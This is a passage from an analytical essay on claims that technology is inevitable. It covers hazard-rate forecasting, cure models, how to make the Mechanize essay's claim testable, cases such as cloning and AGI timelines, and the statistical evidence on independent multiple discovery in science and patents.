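With a hazard rate of 5% a year, e^(−ht) after 30 years is about 0.223. For a forecaster who was 90% sure of the claim, multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.201. Dividing that by 0.301, which is 0.201 plus the initial 0.1 probability that the claim is false, gives about 0.67. The forecaster should now be only about 67% sure, though the wait hasn't refuted the claim. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, e^(−ht) is about 0.97, and the credence stays near 0.90.

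| Hazard rate, if the technology is coming | Chance, at the start, that it arrives within 30 years | Credence that it will come, after 30 years without it | Wait needed to bring the credence down to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 70% | 0.67 | 44 years |
| 1% a year | 23% | 0.87 | 220 years |
| 0.1% a year | 3% | 0.90 | 2,200 years |

A forecaster who has never given a hazard rate can always choose the bottom row after a disappointing wait, because an undated claim doesn't rule it out. But choosing that row means accepting that the technology had only a 3% chance of arriving in those 30 years. A forecaster can't consistently use a 5% hazard rate to warn that a machine is nearly here and a 0.1% rate to explain why it hasn't come.

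A forecaster may be unsure which rate is right. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.45 to arrival at the 5% rate, 0.45 to arrival at the 0.1% rate and 0.1 to never. After 30 years without the technology, these become about 0.16, 0.69 and 0.16. Her credence that it will come at all has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.84, because she has mostly shifted towards thinking that the technology is slow to arrive rather than impossible.

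Hazard rates can also change. If a machine needs a material that nobody can make yet, its hazard rate may be almost zero today but might jump once the material exists, so 30 years without the machine are only weak evidence against the forecast. This is a fair defence against critics who count every year since the idea was first proposed, but only if the forecaster can say what should raise the rate and accepts that years without the machine are stronger evidence against the forecast after that has happened.

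### Cure models

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to know whether a treatment cures people or only delays a relapse. A patient who has been well for two years may be cured, or may be about to fall ill again. Survival analysis, the study of how long things take to happen, deals with this using cure models. A standard one is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t).

S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, and π is the share who never will. S₀(t) is the share who have not relapsed by time t among those who eventually will. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0, so S(t) falls from 1 and levels off at π.

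π becomes visible only when the curve levels off. For example, one treatment might cure half its patients, while the rest relapse at a hazard rate of 10% a year. Another might cure nobody, with everyone relapsing at a hazard rate of 5% a year. After two years, about 91% of the first group and 90% of the second are still well, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. After 30 years, the figures are about 52% and 22%.

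With short follow-up, a high cure rate and quick relapses can produce nearly the same results as a low cure rate and slow relapses. If the statistician assumes nothing about the shape of S₀, the problem is worse, because any value of π from zero up to the share still well at the end of the study fits the data exactly. Assuming a particular shape gives an earlier answer, but one that comes partly from the assumption. Without that assumption, the study has to last long enough for almost all the relapses to happen, with enough patients still under observation to show that the curve is flat.

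The forecaster's calculation was a cure model with π equal to 0.1, where "cured" means that the technology never comes and the 0.301 is S(30). In a trial, π is a proportion of patients, which a long enough study can measure from the flat part of the survival curve. But a single technology either will come or won't, so its π is only a degree of belief. The only observation so far is that the technology hasn't come, and one case can't produce a curve from which to measure π.

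Farnam Street quotes Popper making much the same point about history. He held that scientists have to test a law on new instances before they can take it seriously, which they can't do if they only ever observe one unique process. In his example, watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly, though an entomologist who has seen other caterpillars can predict it easily.

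The obvious remedy is to study many technologies together, as a medical trial studies many patients. A historian could list the machines that people in 1900 expected, and count how many had arrived by 1950 and by 2000. This would give an estimate of π, the share that will never arrive, but the forecaster would still have to argue that the new technology belongs on the list. π would probably be much lower for a list of improved engines than for a list of perpetual motion machines. The historian would also still have to ask whether the machines that hadn't arrived by 2000 were late or would never arrive.

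### The comparison with mortality

Defenders of undated claims can point out that some are obviously reasonable. "Everyone now alive will die" has no date, and no finite wait could refute it, since a person who reached 500 might still die at 501. Hardly anyone doubts it for that reason. A claim can be true and well supported even if waiting could never show it to be false.

That is correct, and Popper would have to agree with at least part of it. He rejected the spell for reasons other than observation, so he could hardly forbid others to accept an undated claim for such reasons. He also accepted that scientists can predict the life cycles of organisms, because these cycles repeat and the species changes very slowly.

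"Everyone will die" has no date, but it has evidence behind it that predictions about most unbuilt technologies lack. Billions of people have died, so actuaries know roughly what share of 80-year-olds will die within a year, and that the share rises steeply with age. The claim therefore comes with many dated predictions, such as that almost none of today's 80-year-olds will be alive in 40 years. If half of them were, people would rightly begin to doubt what they thought they knew about mortality.

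Evidence from other cases can support a claim about a single case in the same way. An atom of uranium-238 has an even chance of lasting about 4.5 billion years, so watching a particular atom will never refute the claim that it will decay. Physicists are confident anyway, because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of identical atoms. Technologies can't be studied this way because there is no comparable supply of identical ones.

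It might be possible to refute a prediction with no date by using theory instead of observation. Lamport observes that someone who watches an endless run of a program can't tell from the run alone that it will never finish, but someone who knows the algorithm may be able to. He also argues that a guarantee without a date can be useful. Understanding why a program eventually finishes can help an engineer work out whether it finishes quickly enough, and learning that it never finishes is certainly useful, because it then won't finish in a billion years either.

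Proving that a program will finish requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument. In a simple case, the programmer finds a whole number that falls with every step and can't go below zero. A program that counts down from a million must stop, even if nobody has timed it.

An equally strong argument that a technology will arrive would need something that research is sure to use up, such as a finite list of problems that gets shorter every year. Engineers sometimes have such a list near the end of a project. Earlier on, solving one problem often reveals several more, and nobody knows how long the list is. Physics can show that a machine is possible, which is a good reason to reject the claim that nobody could ever build it. Showing that somebody will build it also requires an argument about what people will keep trying to do, and they can change their minds.

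## How to restate the claim so that evidence can count against it

A defender of inevitability can make the claim testable by settling six things before looking at how history turned out:

1. the capability, described at a level of detail that stays fixed afterwards
2. the actors who would build it, and the actors who would try to stop them
3. the set of policies that will supposedly fail
4. the longest delay that the claim allows those policies to cause
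5. the probability that the claim is right
6. the observations that would count as a failure

People most often skip the last item, and a deadline doesn't replace it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute.

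Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that people who post questions on the forecasting website use Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, named after a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

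### The Mechanize claim, line by line

The Mechanize essay's central claim is that when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, "efforts to prevent its development will fail". Nearly every part of this claim is so vague that even someone who could see the future would struggle to say whether it came true.

Barnett and colleagues don't say how large an advantage has to be to count as overwhelming, or how many years count as quick. The capability they care about most is the automation of virtually all jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines a similar capability more exactly. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical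 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a good model of a fixed description, but it covers less than the essay does, because software could meet it while people still did physical jobs such as cleaning.

It is also unclear whose efforts the claim covers. When Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, it was trying to keep the technology from other countries while using it at home. The ban's failure is evidence about what one country can do alone, but much weaker evidence about what all the capable countries could do together. The word "efforts" could also mean anything from a licensing rule to a treaty with inspectors.

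The essay's most serious omission is the length of delay that would count against its claim. It rules out only forgoing a technology entirely, which "seems to be beyond our capabilities", so an effort that held a technology back for 200 years would still count as a failure if somebody built it in year 201. The essay also gives no probability, and its wording varies from "will fail", which sounds close to certain, to "seems", which does not.

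One possible restatement, with invented thresholds, is that export bans, licensing laws and treaties without inspections will delay the first working version of a technology by more than ten years in at most one case in ten. This covers any technology that at least three countries could afford to develop and that would raise a country's output by at least a fifth within ten years of adoption, compared with the best substitute. The claimant also has to say how to estimate when the technology would have arrived without the restriction, perhaps from engineers' forecasts made before it began.

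One long delay would not refute this version, because it allows for some exceptions. But suppose ten technologies qualified and restrictions held up three of them for more than ten years. If the true rate of such delays were one in ten and the cases were independent, three or more would occur only about 7% of the time, so a defender of the claim would need to explain the result.

The repaired claim is also much narrower than the essay's. It leaves out treaties with inspections, which might well be the policy that supporters of an AI pause want. The defender can add such treaties to the set, but then needs historical cases in which governments tried something comparable.

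### When an exception is fair

An escape clause is a condition added to a claim that excuses it from an apparent counterexample. Such a condition is legitimate if the claimant states it beforehand, other people can measure it, and it applies to the cases that support the claim as well as to those that seem to contradict it. For example, a chemist can legitimately say that water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, because anyone with a barometer can check whether the claim covers a particular kettle before heating the water.

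The essay treats nuclear power as an exception because it has close substitutes. This condition is reasonably easy to measure, for example by comparing the cost of electricity from coal and from uranium, and it makes economic sense that people will give up something they can easily replace. But the essay introduces the condition only when it discusses nuclear power, after making its broader claim about technology in general. Drago complains that this narrows the claim. Narrowing a claim is fine as long as its defenders stop using the broad version.

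The essay doesn't apply the condition carefully to its supporting cases. It cites the failure of Catholic monarchies to curtail the growth of Protestantism as evidence that control of the printing press failed. That concerns the ideas people printed, and the monarchies were trying to license and censor presses rather than do without them. The US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the authorities a backdoor, as a substitute for strong encryption. Whether it was a close substitute depends on how much users minded the backdoor, and the essay doesn't show that strong encryption gave anyone an overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons surely qualify, and industrial machinery probably does. Applying the condition evenly might leave the essay with two supporting cases instead of four.

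The same condition could also count against the essay's conclusion about AI. Drago thinks a combination of narrow systems, cheap local models and personal assistants might compete with agents that replace workers. If so, full automation has a good substitute and, by the essay's own reasoning, should be easy to restrict. Policy can also create substitutes. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete with fossil fuels. So anyone who treats the lack of a substitute as permanent has to assume that nobody will pay to develop one.

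### How long has human cloning been possible?

Barnett and colleagues give two reasons why the absence of human cloning doesn't count against their claim. Its benefits are slow to arrive, and it became feasible only a short time ago. These reasons are hard to reconcile. If slow benefits exclude cloning from the claim, the time that has passed is irrelevant, and cloning will still be excluded after ten generations. If the claim does cover cloning, they need to say how many generations without it would count against the claim.

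It also isn't obvious when the generation began. If it began with the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, about 28 years had passed by the time of the essay. But *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) reports that scientists first cloned human embryos only in 2013, and that a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in January 2018. That team got two live births from about 80 embryos.

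Rhesus monkeys were even harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe putting 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogate mothers. One monkey was born alive, and it died within a day. They then took the inner cells of cloned embryos, which form the body, and put them into the outer layer of ordinary fertilised embryos, which helps form the placenta. From 113 cloned embryos, this method produced one healthy male, which was still alive more than two years later.

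If the odds are similar for humans, cloning a person may be feasible only in a sense that no responsible doctor would accept. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called human cloning unnecessary and extraordinarily difficult. This helps Barnett and colleagues, since a barely feasible technology is a poor counterexample. It also makes cloning a weaker example of restraint, since people may have left it alone mainly because it was hard and not very useful.

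The law doesn't fully explain the absence of clones. Greely, a Stanford law professor, says that many countries never banned human cloning, yet by 2020 nobody seemed to have tried to make a baby from a cloned human embryo. He was surprised because several people had announced such plans in the years after Dolly, including a religious group that claimed 14 cloned children but never let anyone test them. Lin (2026) says in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that nobody has yet succeeded. Greely adds that from 2006 scientists could turn ordinary body cells into something like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the medical reason for cloning embryos. If that was decisive, the substitute clause explains part of the cloning case better than either of the essay's excuses.

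Whatever the starting date, a test should measure the lag the same way in cases that support the claim and cases that count against it. If the two-year lag before GPT-4 supports Barnett and colleagues, a lag of 12 or 28 years should count at least slightly against them.

Drago goes further and calls their position unfalsifiable, because he thinks they judge a technology's importance by whether and when it arrived. This is a little unfair, since they excuse nuclear power and cloning for reasons that don't depend on the outcome: the price of other fuels and the slowness of human generations. But without thresholds, nobody could use those reasons to classify a new case in advance. A fairer test would be to give historians descriptions of many technologies as they looked before anyone tried to restrict them, with the outcomes hidden, and ask them to rate how large and how quick the advantages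 would be. Researchers would then compare the ratings with what happened.

### Which societies count as evidence

Determinists can use escape clauses to exclude whole societies from the evidence. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. A determinist could answer that the Aztecs were not a technological civilisation in the relevant sense. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) names this move after the man who says that no Scotsman would do something and, when shown one who did, replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

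Maas considers several ways of deciding which civilisations count and finds problems with all of them. If a society must have monuments, roads and an army to count, then finding that all civilisations developed these things is circular. A test based on enduring art favours people who built in stone. The Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar in the second century, but lightning eventually burned them down. A test based on welfare would exclude the technology of oppressive empires. A test based on survival selects successful societies, so it is bound to find that they did well.

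The determinist's best answer is that the claim is about industrial societies, where firms must adopt the better machine or go bankrupt. Heilbroner argued in a later essay, which Maas quotes, that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides technology, so its path is easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. On this view, the Aztecs' lack of carts is not much of an objection.

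Maas replies that agrarian societies were less static than people assume, and that historians disagree about what caused the industrial take-off. If the cause was cheap coal, perhaps only mining technology matters. Other historians credit the printing press, a dense population or a culture of improvement, and each theory would make a different set of earlier societies relevant. This is a good objection to grading ancient societies by how close they came to industry. But a determinist can avoid it by limiting the claim to competitive market economies, which is a reasonable restriction.

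But that determinist has to give up some favourite evidence. Neither Aztec Mexico in 1519 nor the Spain that Cortés came from had a capitalist economy. If the Aztecs' lack of carts doesn't count against the claim, the irrigation, street grids and currency that Barnett and colleagues cite can't count for it. Modern market economies are also poor substitutes for isolated societies, because they trade with each other and copy each other's machines.

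Maas recommends ruling societies "in, not out", so that historians consider both convergent and divergent cases, but accepts that recent societies can probably teach us more about the present. A determinist could still follow this rule and include the Aztecs but give them almost no weight, so people need to agree on the weights, as well as the list of societies, before they look at the results.

### Four kinds of test

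Historians could test claims of inevitability in at least four ways, and each way bears on a different claim.

| Test | Claim it could refute | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How often separate people make the same discovery | Individual inventors are replaceable | For most discoveries, nobody else was close |
| Whether separated societies develop the same things | Technologies come in roughly the same form and order | Societies with similar needs and materials took different routes |
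| How long inventions take once they are feasible | Inventions follow quickly after their prerequisites | Many inventions took generations or centuries |
| How much restrictions delay a technology | No policy in a stated set can cause a long delay | Restricted technologies arrived much later than similar unrestricted ones |

When two teams succeed separately, the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much later the invention would have come without the first team. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in March 1937 and Frank Whittle ran his in April, so without von Ohain the first run might have come a month later. Discoveries made only once could count against inevitability, but Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton's view that they are residual cases "requiring special explanation". If every one of them gets such an explanation, even a very low rate of rediscovery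 can't count against the claim.

*Are technologies inevitable* imagines a parallel universe whose history split from ours soon after *Homo sapiens* evolved, and asks whether its inhabitants would have the wheel or the steam engine by 2022. Nobody can run that experiment. The closest available substitute is to compare real societies that lost contact with each other, though they had different animals, metals and crops.

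Measuring the lag between when an invention became feasible and when it was made requires a date of feasibility that doesn't depend on the date of invention. A historian who reasons that an invention can't have been feasible much earlier, or somebody would have made it, will always find a short lag. The date of feasibility can be uncertain even when the records are excellent, as with cloning.

Policy resistance doesn't follow from any of the other claims, so the only way to test it directly is to measure the effect of restrictions. But restrictions are hard to study fairly because governments don't choose their targets at random. Restrictions will look more effective than they are if governments mostly restrict technologies that few people want, and less effective if governments act only once a technology is popular.

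### Separating whether from when

Forecasters can't rerun history, but they can write down their expectations before the outcome is known. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80% in both groups. For the year, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

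It would be easy to read this as saying that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050. They don't, because the dates assume that it arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives approximate chances for someone who doesn't make that assumption. (The approximation is rough, since the medians may come from different people.)

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Approximate chance overall | Chance it will still come before 2100, if it hasn't by then |
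|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The last column shows how much each decade without AGI should count against the claim. If there were still no AGI in 2065 and no other news, a forecaster who had started with these numbers and was still 80% sure would be ignoring the evidence.

The remaining 20% covers the chance that AGI never comes, that it arrives after 2100, or that it exists but most of the panel won't say so. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on what a particular group says, with an exception for formal or well-defined terms. The panel's definition is fairly precise, so the exception may apply, but its members could still disagree about whether a system meets it.

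Asking the same question with several deadlines also distinguishes early arrival from late. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed a question on whether the US and China would sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Forecasters put the chance of a treaty at 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035 and 50% before 2040. Those figures imply that in each year of the 2030s, if no treaty had yet been signed, the chance of one being signed that year would be about 4%.

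A forecasting question may not distinguish "very late" from "never". Metaculus' *When will the first clone of a prominent historical figure be born?* (2020) had a median answer of 2112 in December 2024, with 40.3% of the probability after 2150. Someone who expected the clone in 2160 and someone who thought it would never exist would both put their probability after 2150. A separate "never" option would record their disagreement, though no resolution date could prove "never" right.

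A question's wording can also assume that the technology will arrive. Metaculus' *Will the first human clone be made in China?* (2022) stood at 38.3% in December 2024 and was due to resolve in 2080. From the title alone, a forecaster can't tell whether 38.3% is the chance that China will be first if somebody clones a human, or the chance that somebody will clone a human by 2080 and the first clone will be made in China. The question needs a rule for how it resolves if nobody has cloned a human by then.

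A good resolution date settles whether the technology arrived in time, and a large collection of such questions can show whether forecasters who say 80% are right about 80% of the time. Neither shows whether a policy would have made a difference. A panel's 80% already includes whatever chance its members gave to wars, regulation and pauses, so it doesn't measure how likely the technology would be to arrive despite any one of them. Forecasters could instead give one set of dates for a world with a treaty and another for a world without it, but the gap between the two might not be the treaty's effect. If governments signed only because a dangerous system looked close, the treaty would tend to coincide with early arrival dates and might appear to have sped the system up.

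## What independent discovery shows

If inventors are replaceable, two people should often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. Sociologists call these discoveries "multiples" and those made by only one person or team "singletons". Multiples are the main evidence for the replaceability claim.

Ogburn and Thomas collected nearly 150 multiples for their 1922 article. Well-known cases include calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both proposed. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed 264 multiples in 1961. The psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade compiling the largest list. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives its size as 1,434 cases, while Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* gives 1,546.

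These lists prove that multiples happen, but as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they can't show how common multiples are because nobody counted the discoveries made only once.

Inventions counted as independent discoveries of the same thing can also be less alike than they look. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Kelly writes that Gray filed three hours before Bell, while other accounts put Bell's lawyer first. The order matters less than the fact that Gray filed a caveat, a notice of an invention he had not yet completed. The caveat is good evidence that somebody else had the idea, but weaker evidence that a working telephone would have come just as soon without Bell.

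The case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, is closer to an experiment, because he left many of his discoveries unpublished and other people made them again without knowing about his work. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton used this case to argue that no individual mind can explain a discovery. But rediscovery could take decades. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827.

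Merton believed that the lists badly undercount multiples. He wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of them, and he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One reason for the undercount is that scientists who see a rival ahead of them often drop the work. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who did so when he noticed other authors following the same line. This problem affects nearly every attempt to count multiples.

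Merton's claim was also conditional. In a passage that Simonton (2004) quotes in *Creativity in Science*, he said that discoveries become virtually inevitable as the necessary knowledge accumulates and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. Anyone who argues from multiples to inevitability is assuming that the background knowledge exists, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr has pointed out. They are also assuming that there are enough investigators, and a pause is an attempt to reduce that number.

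### Blindfolded apple pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model of multiples in 1963. Suppose that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random. Some apples will have one hand on them, some will have several, and some will have none. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many small, independent chances to happen. If the average number of pickers per apple is μ, the share of apples with exactly k pickers is

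P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here μ is 1. The table compares the result with Merton's 264 multiples.

| Independent discoverers | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close for pairs, triplets and quadruplets, but Merton's list has far more large groups than expected. Simonton found a similar pattern in his own cases and thought it showed that chance plays a large part in who discovers what. Kelly cites this result as evidence for inevitability, since it suggests that discoverers are interchangeable.

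But the same model leaves 368 apples on the tree. If possible discoveries are like apples, more than a third of them go undiscovered. A defender of inevitability can reply that more pickers will come. A second thousand pickers would leave only 135 apples, and five thousand in total would leave about 7. This is a good defense of the claim that discoveries arrive eventually if research continues, but it depends on pickers continuing to come, and some apples could still stay on the tree for a long time.

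In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that people stop looking for a discovery once they hear that someone else has made it, so each discovery should make a repeat less likely. They thought a model that included this effect fitted the historical lists better and supported the older view that discoveries come from the state of knowledge at the time.

Simonton replied with six computer simulations. In the more elaborate ones, scientists heard about each other's successes and failures, possible discoveries ran out, or the chance of success varied. All six produced the same pattern of pairs, triplets and larger groups, so communication between scientists is compatible with a large role for chance. However, the simulations differed in how many discoveries nobody made. The figure of 368 therefore depends on Price's assumptions, and no list of multiples can show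 how many discoveries people have missed.

### Searching 40 million papers

Li and colleagues tried to find multiples automatically, in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. D is near 1 if later authors cite the paper but not the work it built on.

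They argue that a paper with a high D has displaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs displaced candles. They treat two such papers as versions of the same discovery if both displaced the same reference. As evidence, they report that papers in the top 2% by D shared a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if the fields were random. This shows that a high-D paper and its most-cited reference usually belong to the same area of research. But the areas are as broad as molecular biology, so two papers can share one without answering the same question.

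They then selected 12,564 papers published between 1900 and 2020, each with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and looked for papers that shared a most-cited reference. The group sizes had a long tail, meaning large groups were much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Merton's list, Simonton's list and a set of 880 multiples from protein research had the same long tail. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton had the wrong mathematics but was correct that discoveries are inevitable under the right conditions.

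Displacing the same reference is poor evidence of independence, as two of their own examples show. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both built on Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, and theirs is a real multiple because Turing had worked out his main result before he learned of Church's. In the other example, the structure of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix, and so did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But these two teams did not work independently, because Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took under Franklin's supervision, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements.

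Two papers with different ideas can also displace the same reference. Gas lamps and light bulbs, for example, both replaced candles but are different inventions.

Even perfect evidence of independence would show only that each discoverer was replaceable, not that the discovery was inevitable. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the breakthroughs they studied had no independent counterpart, so we can't tell from the long tail whether most breakthroughs are multiples. They also accept that funding and infrastructure affect when breakthroughs happen.

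The index can also miss real multiples. In November 1974, two teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and cited each other's papers. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) calculated in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that these citations lowered one paper's D from 0.80 to −0.64, because later papers that cited both were counted as citing a paper along with its reference. A search that requires a D above 0.2 would exclude that paper.

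Kim and colleagues developed a different method, which looks for papers that later research uses in similar ways. It produced 18,417 candidate pairs in physics, and they checked 80 highly cited papers from these pairs by hand. In 34 cases, the authors acknowledged that somebody else had made the discovery independently. In another 30, the same authors had published one discovery in two papers, which is no evidence that someone else would have made it. The remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. Even among highly cited papers, fewer than half of the cases checked were independent discoveries, so automatic counts need a lot of checking.

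The long tail itself is probably real, since it also appears in the lists compiled by hand. It suggests that some discoveries attract many more people than others. Suppose that 100 of Price's apples are shiny and attract half of the 1,000 pickers, while the other half choose at random among the remaining 900. On average, fewer than one of the shiny apples will go unpicked, but about 516 of the dull ones will. The total left on the tree rises from 368 to about 517. A long tail therefore supports the view that prominent discoveries are safe from accidents, but counts against extending that view to all discoveries.

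### How often does somebody else get there first?

A better way to estimate the rate of multiple discovery is to start with all the research in a field, including discoveries made only once. Clancy reviews several attempts to do this, and most find that multiple discovery is rare.

In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American academic scientists, and more than 60% said that somebody had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) gives his sample as 1,947, with a response rate of 89%. Kelly gives it as 1,718, but the abstract of Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) uses that number for the individuals in one part of the analysis.

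That result is weaker evidence for replaceability than it seems, because a career contains many projects. Only 1.2% said they had already lost the race on their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were half finished on average, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project. The two results are consistent, because at that risk a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of losing at least one race.

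Structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has unusually good records. Scientists must upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and the record stays hidden until about the time of publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to identify cases where two teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Clancy cites an earlier version of their work, in which 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The percentage of projects is higher because every race includes at least two projects.

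For Price's orchard to match that rate, with only about 3% of the picked apples having two or more pickers, there would have to be about 60 pickers for 1,000 apples, and about 940 apples would stay on the tree. Laboratories don't choose proteins at random, so the 940 isn't a literal estimate. But the calculation shows how much stronger the case for inevitability looks when a list leaves out the singletons.

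Hill and Stein's main count also leaves out teams that gave up before uploading anything, so the true rate of overlap is higher. How much higher is hard to say. Scientists' own impressions, which Kelly considers by far the strongest evidence that multiples are everywhere, are not a reliable guide. When Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, the respondents estimated the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, but the rate in the records was about 3%.

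Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looked for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or roughly one pair for every 2,700 papers. This is certainly an undercount, because a pair qualifies only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that his method relies on scientists' willingness to share credit. It wouldn't work for inventions, where the law usually gives the patent to one party.

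Patent records also give evidence of simultaneous invention. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, rather than the first to apply, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy counts 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. This figure probably greatly understates how often someone else would have come up with the same invention, because inventors who discover an earlier patent have little reason to apply. Clancy also uses applications rejected for lack of novelty to estimate that later applicants reinvent at most about 8% of patents within a decade, though some of those applicants may have been copying.

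When two inventors claim the same invention, they have often made it at nearly the same time. In a study of patent interferences that Kelly cites, the dates by which the two sides could prove they had a working model were within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. But these figures cover only inventions that had a rival, and most patents have no known second inventor to compare.

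### If the discoverer had given up

Clancy uses the chance that two teams finish the same project at about the same time to estimate the chance that somebody would eventually replace a team that gave up. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else will publish the result in that time. If the team drops the idea and the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 67% for p = 2% and 54% for p = 3%.

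| Chance per year that somebody else publishes | Chance of no publication in 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 2% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 12% | 10 years |

So a typical abandoned idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished for two decades. If a project takes two years instead of one, the same 2% to 3% risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance of remaining unpublished rises to between 74% and 82%. It rises further if some ideas are more likely to be found than others, because discoveries then concentrate on those ideas and leave more of the rest unpublished.

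The weakest assumption is that the yearly chance stays constant. Clancy notes that a missed discovery might become easier as people learn more about the subject, or harder as they lose interest and move on. Protein structures became much easier to find. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released structures for about 200 million proteins, predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Even a protein that every laboratory had ignored for decades could then have a predicted structure. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had uploaded, so it could replace any one of those laboratories much more easily than all of them.

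Clancy's calculation also treats every idea alike, but more people pursue important ideas. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom likewise found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have someone else publish the same result before them.

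If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance of waiting more than 20 years for it falls to 12%. Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration, and nobody has measured it. He concludes that the major ideas in science and technology are fairly secure, while the lesser ones are not. The exceptions are major ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, since few people look for them.

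This is probably the best case for replaceability, and it applies well to a machine that could do most human jobs, because everybody can see its value in advance. But a 10% yearly chance still means an average wait of ten years, and the chance would have to be about 50% for the average wait to be two years. Kelly quotes Walter Isaacson, Albert Einstein's biographer, who thought that somebody else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly takes this to mean that even the greatest genius was barely ahead of schedule. Someone who wanted ten years to prepare for a technology could conclude instead that Einstein was well ahead.

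### When war divided the scientists

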